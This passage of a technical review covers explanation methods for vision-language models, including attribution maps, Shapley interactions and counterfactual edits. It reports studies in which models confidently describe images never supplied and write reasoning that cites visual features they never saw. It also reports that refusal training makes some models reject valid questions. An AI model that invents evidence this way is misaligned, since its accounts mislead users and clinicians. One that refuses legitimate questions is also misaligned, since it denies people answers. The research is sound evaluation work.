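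The method also assumes that someone already knows the answer is wrong. Suppose the photograph contained a real snowboard and the model correctly answered "yes". The same search for regions that affect "no" would probably mark the snowboard, since covering it should change the answer. The resulting map would be small and focused, just as it is for an error. EAGLE can help a developer find out why a known mistake occurred, but a user cannot tell from its map whether there was a mistake.

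### Correct maps of false claims

A map that marks the surfboard is faithful if the surfboard made the model report a snowboard. The map does not support the claim that there is a snowboard, but it can be useful because it directs the reader to the region where the error is visible.

The vent in the kitchen is a worse case. If the model would have written "microwave" even with the vent covered, the vent did not cause the error. A reader who sees it highlighted might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model mistook the vent for a microwave, since both can be metal boxes with slots above a stove. Improving the camera angle or the vision encoder would not fix the error, because the model had already identified the vent correctly.

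Some words fall between these cases because they depend on the scene but not on any one object in it. For example, a model may write "microwave" because it has described the room as a "kitchen", even though the photograph shows no microwave. Masking any single region would not remove the word, but replacing the kitchen with a beach would. A map with one bright patch is therefore wrong, and so is a blank map presented as proof that the photograph played no part. Since the error started with a correct description of the room, the most informative thing to mark may be the word "kitchen" in the caption.

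## Missing images and negative findings

Researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray but did not attach one. It returned a structured radiology report that included the line "No visible pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A radiologist who had examined a real X-ray and found nothing wrong could have written the same line, but would have had evidence that no pneumothorax was there, while GPT-5 had no evidence at all. An attribution map is hard to draw in either case, because GPT-5 received no image to draw it on and the radiologist's conclusion does not come from any one part of the X-ray.

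The example comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The hallucinated microwave was a false detail in the caption of a real photograph, but a mirage can be true. Every line of GPT-5's report would be correct if the patient happened to be healthy.

### How often models describe missing images

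To measure mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. They sent the questions to models without images and, in the main test, without any instructions. GPT-5 judged each response, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

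The rate depended heavily on the prompt. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models detected the missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than through programming interfaces, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. The models seem to rely on the wording of the prompt to tell whether there is an image.

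The models invented specific but inconsistent details. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases more often than normal results, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged it to find something wrong. Mirages can also give false reassurance, as when GPT-5 described a missing chest X-ray as normal.

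### Benchmark scores without images

Mirages can also inflate scores on tests of visual ability. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option academic questions, GPT-5.1 got 76% right with the images and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 25%, and above that baseline GPT-5.1 kept 23 of its 51 points, or 45%. This is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers tried to filter out questions that text-only models could answer.

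The researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had an advantage over the other models because it had trained on questions from the same benchmark and they apparently had not. The result shows that many of the answers could be inferred from the wording of the questions and options, not that the model knew more about chest X-rays than the radiologists.

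Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. They may be right, but the new instruction also asked for a written reason and may have changed the answers in other ways. Benchmark designers often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image. Whatever caused the drop in accuracy, this method probably misses some of those questions.

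### Why written reasoning does not reveal the failure

In these tests, the reasoning that models wrote before answering did not make it obvious that an image was missing. The models described visual features that would lead to their chosen answer and seldom mentioned clues in the question. The small text-only model also learned to write explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those in the benchmark.

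This is less surprising given that a model generates its reasoning the same way as its answer, token by token. "The lungs are clear" is a likely sentence in a radiology report whether or not the model was given an X-ray, and the words don't show which inputs made them likely. Someone with the X-ray can check whether the sentence is true, but a true sentence may still have been a guess. The only way to tell is to change the input and run the model again.

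### Removing the image from a whole answer

The simplest such test is to repeat the question without the image and compare the two answers. Asadi and colleagues want this test to be a standard part of evaluation. They also use it to clean benchmarks by discarding every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, this left only about a quarter of the questions.

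Scores on the remaining questions are easy to misread because the cleaning removes lucky guesses as well as questions that give away their answers. The questions left are ones the model guessed wrong, so a model that ignored images and always repeated the same answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The researchers therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare models that took part in the cleaning.

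For a single answer, the test is informative when the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have read the image correctly and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. Adding up the word-level log ratios described earlier compares the probabilities of the full answer. This gives a finer measure but does not remove the ambiguity.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of a mirage inside the model while an image was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. They then rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs of answers about the same image with opposite labels. Without such pairs, a classifier could succeed by recognising the topic of the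 question.

The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal state. When judging one answer at a time, a linear probe was right 72% of the time for a 2-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, where chance is 50%. A probe that compared the two answers in a pair reached 92% and 77%. The model's internal state therefore contains information about the label, but a user with only one answer would get accuracy closer to the single-answer figures.

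Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that is not there and answer from that. If so, an explanation should point to words in the question in the first case and to features inside the model in the second. However, the evidence is indirect. The pairs were easiest to tell apart on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few clues, and the researchers leave causal tests to future work. Their labels are also ambiguous because the image-removal test counts an answer as mirage-like even when the model reads a normal X-ray correctly, if it would have guessed "normal" without the image.

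### Blank and wrong images

A failed upload is the easiest case to catch, because ordinary software can check whether a request contains an image. A blank or wrong image is harder to catch. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same collection, and an unrelated image from a different collection. They counted any confident answer in the last three cases as a mirage.

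The reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% are shares of all inputs, including the quarter with the correct image. The highest possible rate is therefore 75%, which several models reached. The table converts these rates into the share of blank and wrong images that each model or detector accepted.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image first | With the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
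| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 9% |
| BLIP2 | 100% | 100% | 8% |

Models newer than those in the original study of mirages evidently still had the problem, but the figures in the first column are probably too high. The judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a response that accurately described the wrong image could count as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that was given a caption of the image shown to the model. It found a rate of 45% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 98% in the earlier study, although the prompts and test questions differed.

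Asking the stronger models to classify the image before answering removed most of the mirages. The full detector combines that classification, a check for blank images, and CLIP's score for how well the image matches the question. It tracks this score through CLIP's layers, on the theory that the score should rise in later layers if the image is relevant. This tracking added little, because CLIP's final score alone separated relevant from irrelevant images about as well as the combined score did.

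The combined score did no better than chance at detecting wrong images from the same chest X-ray collection. This may be partly unavoidable, because "Is there a pneumothorax?" is a reasonable question about any chest X-ray, and only the hospital's records can show that the X-ray belongs to another patient. The detector tests only whether the image is relevant, so a model could receive the correct X-ray, pass the test and still answer from the text alone.

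### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training allows mirages because ignoring the image raises the model's loss only slightly. This loss, which training minimises, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The extra loss from ignoring the image equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 95% of the training answers to "Is there a pneumothorax?" are "no". A model that ignores every X-ray and gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20, compared with zero for a perfect reader. If half the answers were "yes", a model that ignored the X-rays would have an average loss of at least 0.69. Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it never rewards the model for declining to answer.

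Their method, TIDE, first trains the connector between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with the correct images. It then trains the language model on each question once with the correct image and once with each of the three kinds of invalid image, teaching it to decline to answer when the image is invalid. The table shows how the choice of training examples for the second stage affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The middle columns give the share of invalid images that led to a mirage.

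| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same collection | Wrong, unrelated | Refusals of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

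Further training on correct images alone made the model much worse, which fits the argument about the training loss. General refusal training did not help either. The model had to see invalid images during training, and learning to decline blank images did not teach it to decline wrong ones.

TIDE's two stages together reduced mirages in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates were 45% to 88% before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. Human annotators found fewer mirages than the automatic judge, so these rates are probably somewhat too high. On a separate benchmark, mirages fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

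The models also refuse some valid questions as a result. For Qwen2.5-VL, false refusals rose from 3% to an average of 15%, ranging from 4% to 25% across four runs that differed only in random seed. One run of InternVL3, another open model, reduced mirages to 3% but refused 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The balance between mirages and false refusals can be adjusted after training. In one Qwen run, making the refusal token less likely cut false refusals from 29% to 10%, with mirages at 10%.

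A detector placed in front of the untrained Qwen model achieved a similar balance, with 6% mirages and 26% false refusals. But the trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45% vs. 38%), because a detector can only block answers, not improve them.

### Why no single region supports "no pneumothorax"

Suppose a model now receives the correct X-ray and answers "no pneumothorax". A positive answer could rest on one place, such as a thin line near the top of the left lung with only air beyond it, but the negative answer covers every place where a pneumothorax could appear. A normal left lung is not enough to support it, because the air could be on the right.

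The usual masking tests work poorly for negative answers. Blacking out part of a normal lung removes information but does not create a pneumothorax, so the model will probably still answer "no". Removing the whole X-ray may not change the answer either, because most patients do not have a pneumothorax. If "no" has a probability of 0.97 with the X-ray and 0.95 without it, the log ratio is only 0.02. But the same model might give "no" a probability of 0.08 if the X-ray showed a pneumothorax. A researcher has to add the missing finding to the image to learn whether a negative answer depends on what the image shows.

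The table shows what such a test could look like on one normal X-ray, with invented numbers.

| Change to the X-ray | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Top of the right lung blacked out | 0.95 |
| Pneumothorax added at the top of the right lung | 0.08 |
| Pneumothorax added at the top of the left lung | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax added at the base of the left lung | 0.90 |

Under this test, the model examined a region if a pneumothorax there would have changed its answer. By that standard, it examined the tops of both lungs but not the base of the left one. A useful explanation would list the regions that passed and failed and show the smallest edit that reversed the answer. An attention map could not replace this list, because a model can attend to a region and still miss what is there. The test depends on realistic edits, since a crude one might change the answer simply because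 it looks strange.

### Evidence from what is absent

In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied the same problem in image classifiers. They define a unit in the network as encoding the absence of a feature if adding that feature to an image makes the unit less active.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a tiny network to sort images of coloured pixels by whether they contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" was connected positively to red and blue pixels and negatively to green ones. When they applied integrated gradients to an image without green, the map highlighted the red and blue pixels. Those pixels did raise the output, but the map left out the rule the network had learned because it could not highlight a green pixel that was not in the image.

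Their remedy is to compute the map for "no green pixel" on an image that does contain one. The green pixel then gets a negative score, which shows that it counts against the answer. The medical equivalent would be to compute the map for "no pneumothorax" on an X-ray that shows one. If the model works properly, the strongest negative scores should fall on the pneumothorax.

Larger classifiers also encode the absence of features. For each unit in the last main layer of several networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In ResNet-50, a standard network, random patches reduced the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen for activating the unit least reduced it to 0.03. Some units important for one dog breed seemed to respond to the absence of features from similar breeds.

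A classifier can also learn to rely on the absence of a feature as a misleading shortcut. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful sticker beside it. They used an existing method to stop the classifier from treating a sticker as evidence that a lesion was benign, but it still treated the lack of a sticker as evidence of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without stickers but only 17% of those with stickers. Penalising reliance on both the presence and the absence of a sticker raised the second figure to 43%.

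A chest X-ray model could make a similar mistake if it answered "no pneumothorax" because there was no chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A map of the patient's own X-ray could not show this, but a map of the same answer on an X-ray with a drain might. But that map would describe how the model treats a drain in another patient's image, so it would not prove that the missing drain decided this patient's result. Editing a drain into the patient's own X-ray would be a more direct test. Hesse and colleagues also warn that negative scores can be noise, and they have not tested the method on vision-language models.

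### MedGround-Bench

Researchers already use edited X-rays to verify explanations, but for findings that are present. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark called MedGround-Bench from three collections in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They turned each abnormality into a question of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). An expert's box does not show what the model used, so they kept a case only if it passed three checks:

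1. The model answered the original question correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image editor removed the abnormality from inside the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editor altered the area outside the box.

They applied these checks to 6,170 questions and six open models, once with direct answers and once with written reasoning. Only about 5% of the question-and-model combinations passed, leaving 3,940 cases. Many correct answers failed. The small Gemma 3 model answered 85% of the questions from one collection correctly, but only 3% passed all the checks. Since the correct answer was always "yes", a model that often answers "yes" would get many questions right without using the abnormality.

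The researchers then tested 11 existing attribution methods on the verified cases. The table gives results for direct answers, averaged over the six models. The score is the area shared by the method's boxes and the expert's boxes, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
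| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention was the best existing method on two collections, but only because it marked very large areas, which covered nearly all of the experts' boxes along with much else. Other methods scored poorly partly because of the rule that converted heat maps into boxes. Adjusting the rule's brightness threshold raised the average score of integrated gradients from 13 to 26, still well below the 38 for MedFocus.

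As in the pointing game, a method can lose points for correctly marking a second region that the model relied on. The checks show that the model needed something inside the expert's box, but it may also have used something outside it.

### MedFocus and its whole-image result

MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It locates 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known regions. It blacks out each region in turn, along with four pairs such as both lungs together, and keeps the model's original answer fixed. The score of a region is

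drop = sum over tokens of max(0, log p(token | full X-ray) − log p(token | region blacked out))

MedFocus gives the region with the largest drop as its explanation, and the region's name is more useful to the reader than a coloured patch. Blacking out that region lowered the answer's probability far more than blacking out a separate region of the same size. MedFocus did best on ImaGenome, the collection that also supplied its list of regions. Its lead on VinDR-CXR was small.

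If no region reduces the answer's probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole image. This is better than forcing a bright spot onto the map, but the result is ambiguous for negative findings. In the invented example above, blacking out the top of the right lung lowered the probability of "no" from 0.97 to 0.95, far too little to count. If the other regions behaved the same way, MedFocus would mark the whole X-ray. It would do the same for a model that had ignored the X-ray and guessed, so a reader could not tell from the explanation whether the model had searched both lungs carefully or not at all.

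The whole-image result was much rarer when models wrote out their reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models use anatomical evidence more consistently. The formula could also explain this, because it adds up drops over every token and ignores increases. A drop of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.29 even though no single token depended much on the region. Dividing the total by the number of tokens, or comparing with random regions of the same size, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

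MedGround-Bench cannot show how any of these methods handle negative findings, because it contains none. The researchers kept only annotated abnormalities, so every verified answer is "yes". The checks also exclude wrong answers and tend to exclude findings that depend on a wider comparison, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

The edited X-rays could still be a starting point. Each verified case includes a version without the abnormality, for which the model changed its answer to "no". Researchers could treat that version as the input and the original X-ray as the edit that reverses the answer. This would give them 3,940 negative answers, each with a known place where a finding would have changed the answer. Each case would test only one place, so researchers would need several edits to the same X-ray to show that a model had checked both lungs.

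## Relations, comparisons and counts

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle to the left of a toaster, and a model writes "The kettle is left of the toaster". One region of the photograph supports "kettle" and another supports "toaster", but no region supports "left" by itself. The word depends on the positions of both objects, so moving either one could make it false. Comparisons work similarly. If two mugs are the same colour, repainting either one a different colour makes "same" false. A count of "two mugs" depends on both mugs and on the absence of any others in the rest of the picture.

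A heat map gives every patch a single score. For "left", it might mark both the kettle and the toaster, but a model that recognised the two objects and guessed their arrangement could produce the same map. If the map for a preposition highlights the object named by the coming noun, it still doesn't show whether the model perceived the arrangement, because it marks an object and not its position relative to another.

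### Two patches with the same scores

The problem appears even with two patches, A and B. Let v(AB) be the model's output when both are visible, v(A) the output when only A is visible, v(B) the output when only B is visible, and v(neither) the output when both are hidden. In one model, each patch adds 0.5 to the output. In another, neither patch changes the output alone, but together they add 1.

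In the second model, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.5. B gets the same score, and so do both patches in the first model. The two heat maps are identical, although only the second model needs the patches together. A further calculation separates them:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score of each patch | Interaction |
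|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch adds 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both patches needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either patch enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The third row is the earlier photograph with two kettles, either of which is enough for the model to output "kettle". Its map is the same as in the other two rows, but its interaction is negative because the patches duplicate each other.

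*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls this quantity the synergy of the pair. It shows that Shapley values always divide a synergy equally among the features involved, which is why the maps agree. The Shapley split between image and text also divides joint effects equally.

For comparisons, the scores can be even less informative. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. If "on" means a red mug and "off" a blue one, the output is high when the mugs have different colours. With two blue mugs as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the same scores to two blue mugs and to two red ones. The interaction between the features differs between the two cases. Changing either blue mug to red makes the colours differ, but changing both makes them match again, so the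 interaction for two red mugs is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Interactions are harder to interpret for real spatial relations, because an object's place in the frame is already a clue. Suppose the kettle is near the left edge and the toaster near the right. With only the kettle visible, a model might reasonably give "left" a probability of 0.80, since most places for the toaster are to the kettle's right. It might also give 0.80 with only the toaster visible, 0.99 with both objects and 0.50 with neither. The interaction is then −0.11, even though the model read the relation correctly. If both objects stood near the middle and the model gave 0.55 for each alone, the interaction would be 0.39. The scale also matters, since the first interaction becomes +1.8 in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A small or negative interaction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the relation.

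### Methods that score pairs

With hundreds of patches, the effect of a pair can depend on which others are visible. A Shapley interaction index averages the interaction term over many sets of visible features. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so researchers have to sample them. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates the index between image patches and words, treating positive values as synergy and negative ones as conflict or redundancy.

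*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents FIxLIP, a method that reduces the computation needed for models such as CLIP. FIxLIP hides random parts of the image and caption, then finds the scores for individual parts and pairs of parts that best predict how well the remaining image and caption match. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, FIxLIP can encode each masked image and each masked caption once and score every combination. In one example, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary map that scores each part separately could highlight both without showing that the model had matched them.

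Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced, applies integrated gradients to a model and then to the resulting scores. The first application measures how much feature A contributed, and the second measures how much feature B affected that contribution. The result is a square table whose entries add up to the change in output from the baseline. For example, a smooth version of the model that needs both patches multiplies two features that each go from 0 to 1. Every entry in its table is 0.25, so the pair gets 0.5 and each patch gets 0.25 for itself, although neither patch has any effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that gives the whole output to the pair, as the Shapley-Taylor index already does.

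The other two methods explain similarity scores. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, which traces the similarity of two images back to pairs of features, one from each image. BiLRP showed that a network had matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head, and that part of the similarity between two frames of a football video came from a corner flag behind the player. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) distributes the interaction term above, with the whole image as A and the whole caption as B, over every patch-word pair.

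| Method | Pairs it scores | Main cost | Nearest test to a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Any two features | An estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each | Simulated data with known interactions |
| FIxLIP | Any two patches, two words, or one of each | About two million similarity scores per explanation | Matching words to up to four objects |
| Integrated Hessians | Any two features | Second derivatives, which scale better than sampling as features increase | Simulated data with known interactions |
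| BiLRP | A feature from each of two images | 200 backward passes, after compressing the network's output to 100 numbers | Counting matching digits in two sequences |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | A patch and a word | 50 gradient steps for each encoder | Captions with one object replaced |

These tests give good evidence that pairwise scores can recover information that single scores lose. In Baniecki and colleagues' test with four objects, ordinary Shapley values got 0.37 for linking each word to the right part of the image, compared with 0.25 for random scores and between 0.81 and 0.86 for FIxLIP. When Moeller and colleagues replaced an object's name in 100 captions with the name of something else, the score between the name and the object's region fell in 95% of cases, compared with 74% on a larger set of automatically generated captions.

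However, none of the tests covered a spatial relation such as "left of". BiLRP's output comes closest to a comparison, but the method does not directly apply to a vision-language model that writes "same", because the model does not first compute a similarity score between two separate images.

CLIP has a further difficulty because the caption is one of its inputs. In a model that writes captions, "left" is the output, and a pair of patches may be enough to explain it. In CLIP, the explanation has to involve three inputs: the kettle, the toaster and the word "left". Moeller and colleagues' method pairs "left" with one patch at a time. FIxLIP can pair the two patches, but the pair's score concerns the whole caption rather than "left" alone. Researchers could instead explain the difference between CLIP's scores for two captions that differ only in "left" and "right". The two patches would then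 be enough, provided the scores differed.

### Does the model use the relation?

CLIP's text encoder may produce nearly the same vector for two captions that differ only in a relation. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and compared the vectors before and after. Their average similarity was 0.992, compared with 0.943 when a colour was changed. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because changing an object's colour could alter several sentences of the caption, while changing a relation altered only one.

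A stricter test used single sentences and swapped the two objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A classifier trained on CLIP's vectors distinguished original from swapped captions only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. The internal state at the relation word identified the relation almost perfectly, so CLIP mostly loses this information when it compresses the caption into one vector. LLaVA-1.5 also kept little information about the relation at the last position of the prompt. But a language model can attend back to the relation word when it answers, so it may not need to store the relation there.

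These tests changed only text. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested whether models use relations in images. They asked ten open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters about pairs of photographs in which the same two objects had swapped places. They also asked each question with the objects in reverse order, so that "Is the kettle left or right of the toaster?" became "Is the toaster left or right of the kettle?" Either change reverses the correct answer. A model that always guessed from the objects alone would give the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it would be right half the time but never on both.

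The table gives results for four of the models, as percentages. The last column is the accuracy squared, which is the share of pairs a model would get right if its errors on the two photographs were unrelated.

| Model | Accuracy | Both right after roles reverse | Both right after positions swap | Expected if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 84.5 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
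| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 85.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

These models clearly use the relation most of the time, but the reason they sometimes fail is harder to identify. The lower scores on pairs don't show whether the models guessed, because unrelated errors and guessing could both produce roughly these figures. If LLaVA-1.5 read 71% of pairs correctly and guessed from the objects in the other 29%, it would get about 85% of single questions and 71% of pairs right. Asking the same questions without the photographs would help tell the two explanations apart, because errors caused by guessing should match the answers the model gives when it can't see the photographs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) includes another useful control, in which the question refers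 only to "object A" and "object B", so the names give no clue to the usual arrangement.

Song and colleagues also examined the internal states of three models, using simple computer-drawn images of coloured shapes instead of photographs. Information about the shapes' positions started in the image tokens, moved to the words for the two objects in the question, and reached the final token in the last layers. The researchers then altered the internal states at the two object words as if the shapes had swapped places, without changing the image. At the most effective layer, this reversed the preferred answer in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the models compare two positions, at least in such simple images. The result also agrees with *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which found that swapping the internal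 states at other words had little effect.

Attribution methods that score image tokens may miss this comparison. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) replaced one object's tokens with another's in Qwen2.5-VL after the vision encoder had processed the image. The model could usually still identify the original relation, so the remaining object's tokens evidently contained enough information to determine it. The interaction between the kettle's tokens and the toaster's could therefore be close to zero even though the relation depends on both objects. To measure that dependence, researchers have to change the picture before the encoder processes it.

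### A correct count without the right evidence

With counts too, a correct word may not have come from the picture. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It or Not?*, asked LLaVA-1.5 how many clocks were in a photograph. It correctly answered "two", but their map for that word did not highlight the relevant evidence. They conclude that the model relied on its language prior, which is plausible because a question about "clocks" suggests more than one, and two is a common number.

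The VaLSe method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the word, discards negative values, and carries the results through the layers. Its map therefore includes information that reached the answer through the words of the question, which makes it better evidence than a plain attention map. VaLSe also removes attention sinks by suppressing positions that are bright for a token with no meaning. But the vision encoder may already have copied information about the clocks to other patches, including the suppressed ones, so a map that misses the clocks does not prove that the model guessed.

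Editing one clock out of the photograph would be a more direct test. If the model still answered "two", it was probably not counting the clocks. If it answered "one", the original answer depended on that clock, whatever the map showed. Adding a third clock would test whether the answer also depended on the rest of the picture.

Pairwise scores are also not enough for larger counts. Suppose a model outputs "three" only when three clocks are visible. Showing any two of them has no effect on that output, so the whole effect comes from all three together. A Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs would give each of the three pairs a third of the credit. The scores would be the same if each pair contributed separately, so the problem with the two patches would recur with pairs.

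### Too many pairs to read

Pairwise explanations can contain too many pairs for anyone to read. Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens form 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and a 30-token caption has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest scoring only pairs among the 72 patches and words with the highest individual scores, which leaves 2,556. But in the table of two-coloured mugs, the features that interact would have individual scores of zero, so this filter could remove the most important pairs.

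Grouping patches into objects is more promising. If the groups are the kettle, the toaster and everything else, there are only three pairs, and eight runs of the model cover every combination of visible groups. The result would fit in a sentence, such as "'Left' depended on the kettle and toaster together". Moeller and colleagues calculate the scores first, then add up those within a phrase or a box around an object. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains models that control robots, measures interactions between whole blocks of input from different stages of a task.

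The grouping must include the right objects, however. If the answer "two" depended on a clock's reflection in a window, and the reflection was grouped under "everything else", the explanation would be hard to interpret. Hiding an object is also difficult when the output concerns its position. A grey box over the kettle still shows where the kettle was, and a model might answer "left" based on the box. Filling the area with realistic background would avoid this.

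The other reply is to show the smallest change that reverses the relation. For "left", this could be a second photograph with the kettle and toaster swapped, along with the model's new answer. For "same colour", it could be a picture with one mug repainted. A reader can understand the pair without knowing what an interaction score is. Song and colleagues' test already has this form, and because it uses real photographs, editing artefacts cannot explain the change in answer.

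There is often more than one smallest change, since moving either object would reverse "left", and showing only one of these moves could suggest that the other object's position did not matter. A reversed answer also doesn't show how much the original word depended on the relation. The probability of "left" might fall only from 0.55 in the first photograph to 0.45 in the second, so the explanation should include both probabilities.

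## Abstract, figurative and clue-based readings

Suppose an icon shows a flame above a frowning face, and a model labels it "angry". A heat map for the label might mark the flame as the clue, but it would not show how the flame led to the label. Most people can fill in that step because they know that fire often stands for anger. The model may have made a different inference, for example by linking the colour red to anger.

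Linguists distinguish two ways a picture can stand for something it does not show. In metonymy, the thing shown belongs to the same situation as the thing meant, as when a gavel stands for a judge. In metaphor, the two belong to different areas of life, as when an advertisement compares ketchup to a volcano. The flame is arguably closer to metaphor and the frown to metonymy, but a heat map would not show the difference.

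### Tracing the step from flame to anger

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, looked for this step inside two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP chose a label for each icon from a list of abstract words, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. Captions in CLIP's training data contain far more concrete words than abstract ones, so the researchers suspected that encoders recognise anger through something more concrete, such as fire.

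The dataset covers 1,355 concepts that people had rated as fairly abstract but easy to picture. "Chemistry" qualified because test tubes can represent it, while "truth" was too hard to picture. The dataset contains 269,610 icons, about 200 per concept. A language model listed what each icon contained and sorted the words into four types: perceptual ("red", "circle"), object ("face"), abstract ("sadness") and text. When people checked lists of ten words against the icons, they found that an average of 0.68 words per list were missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 for randomly assigned lists.

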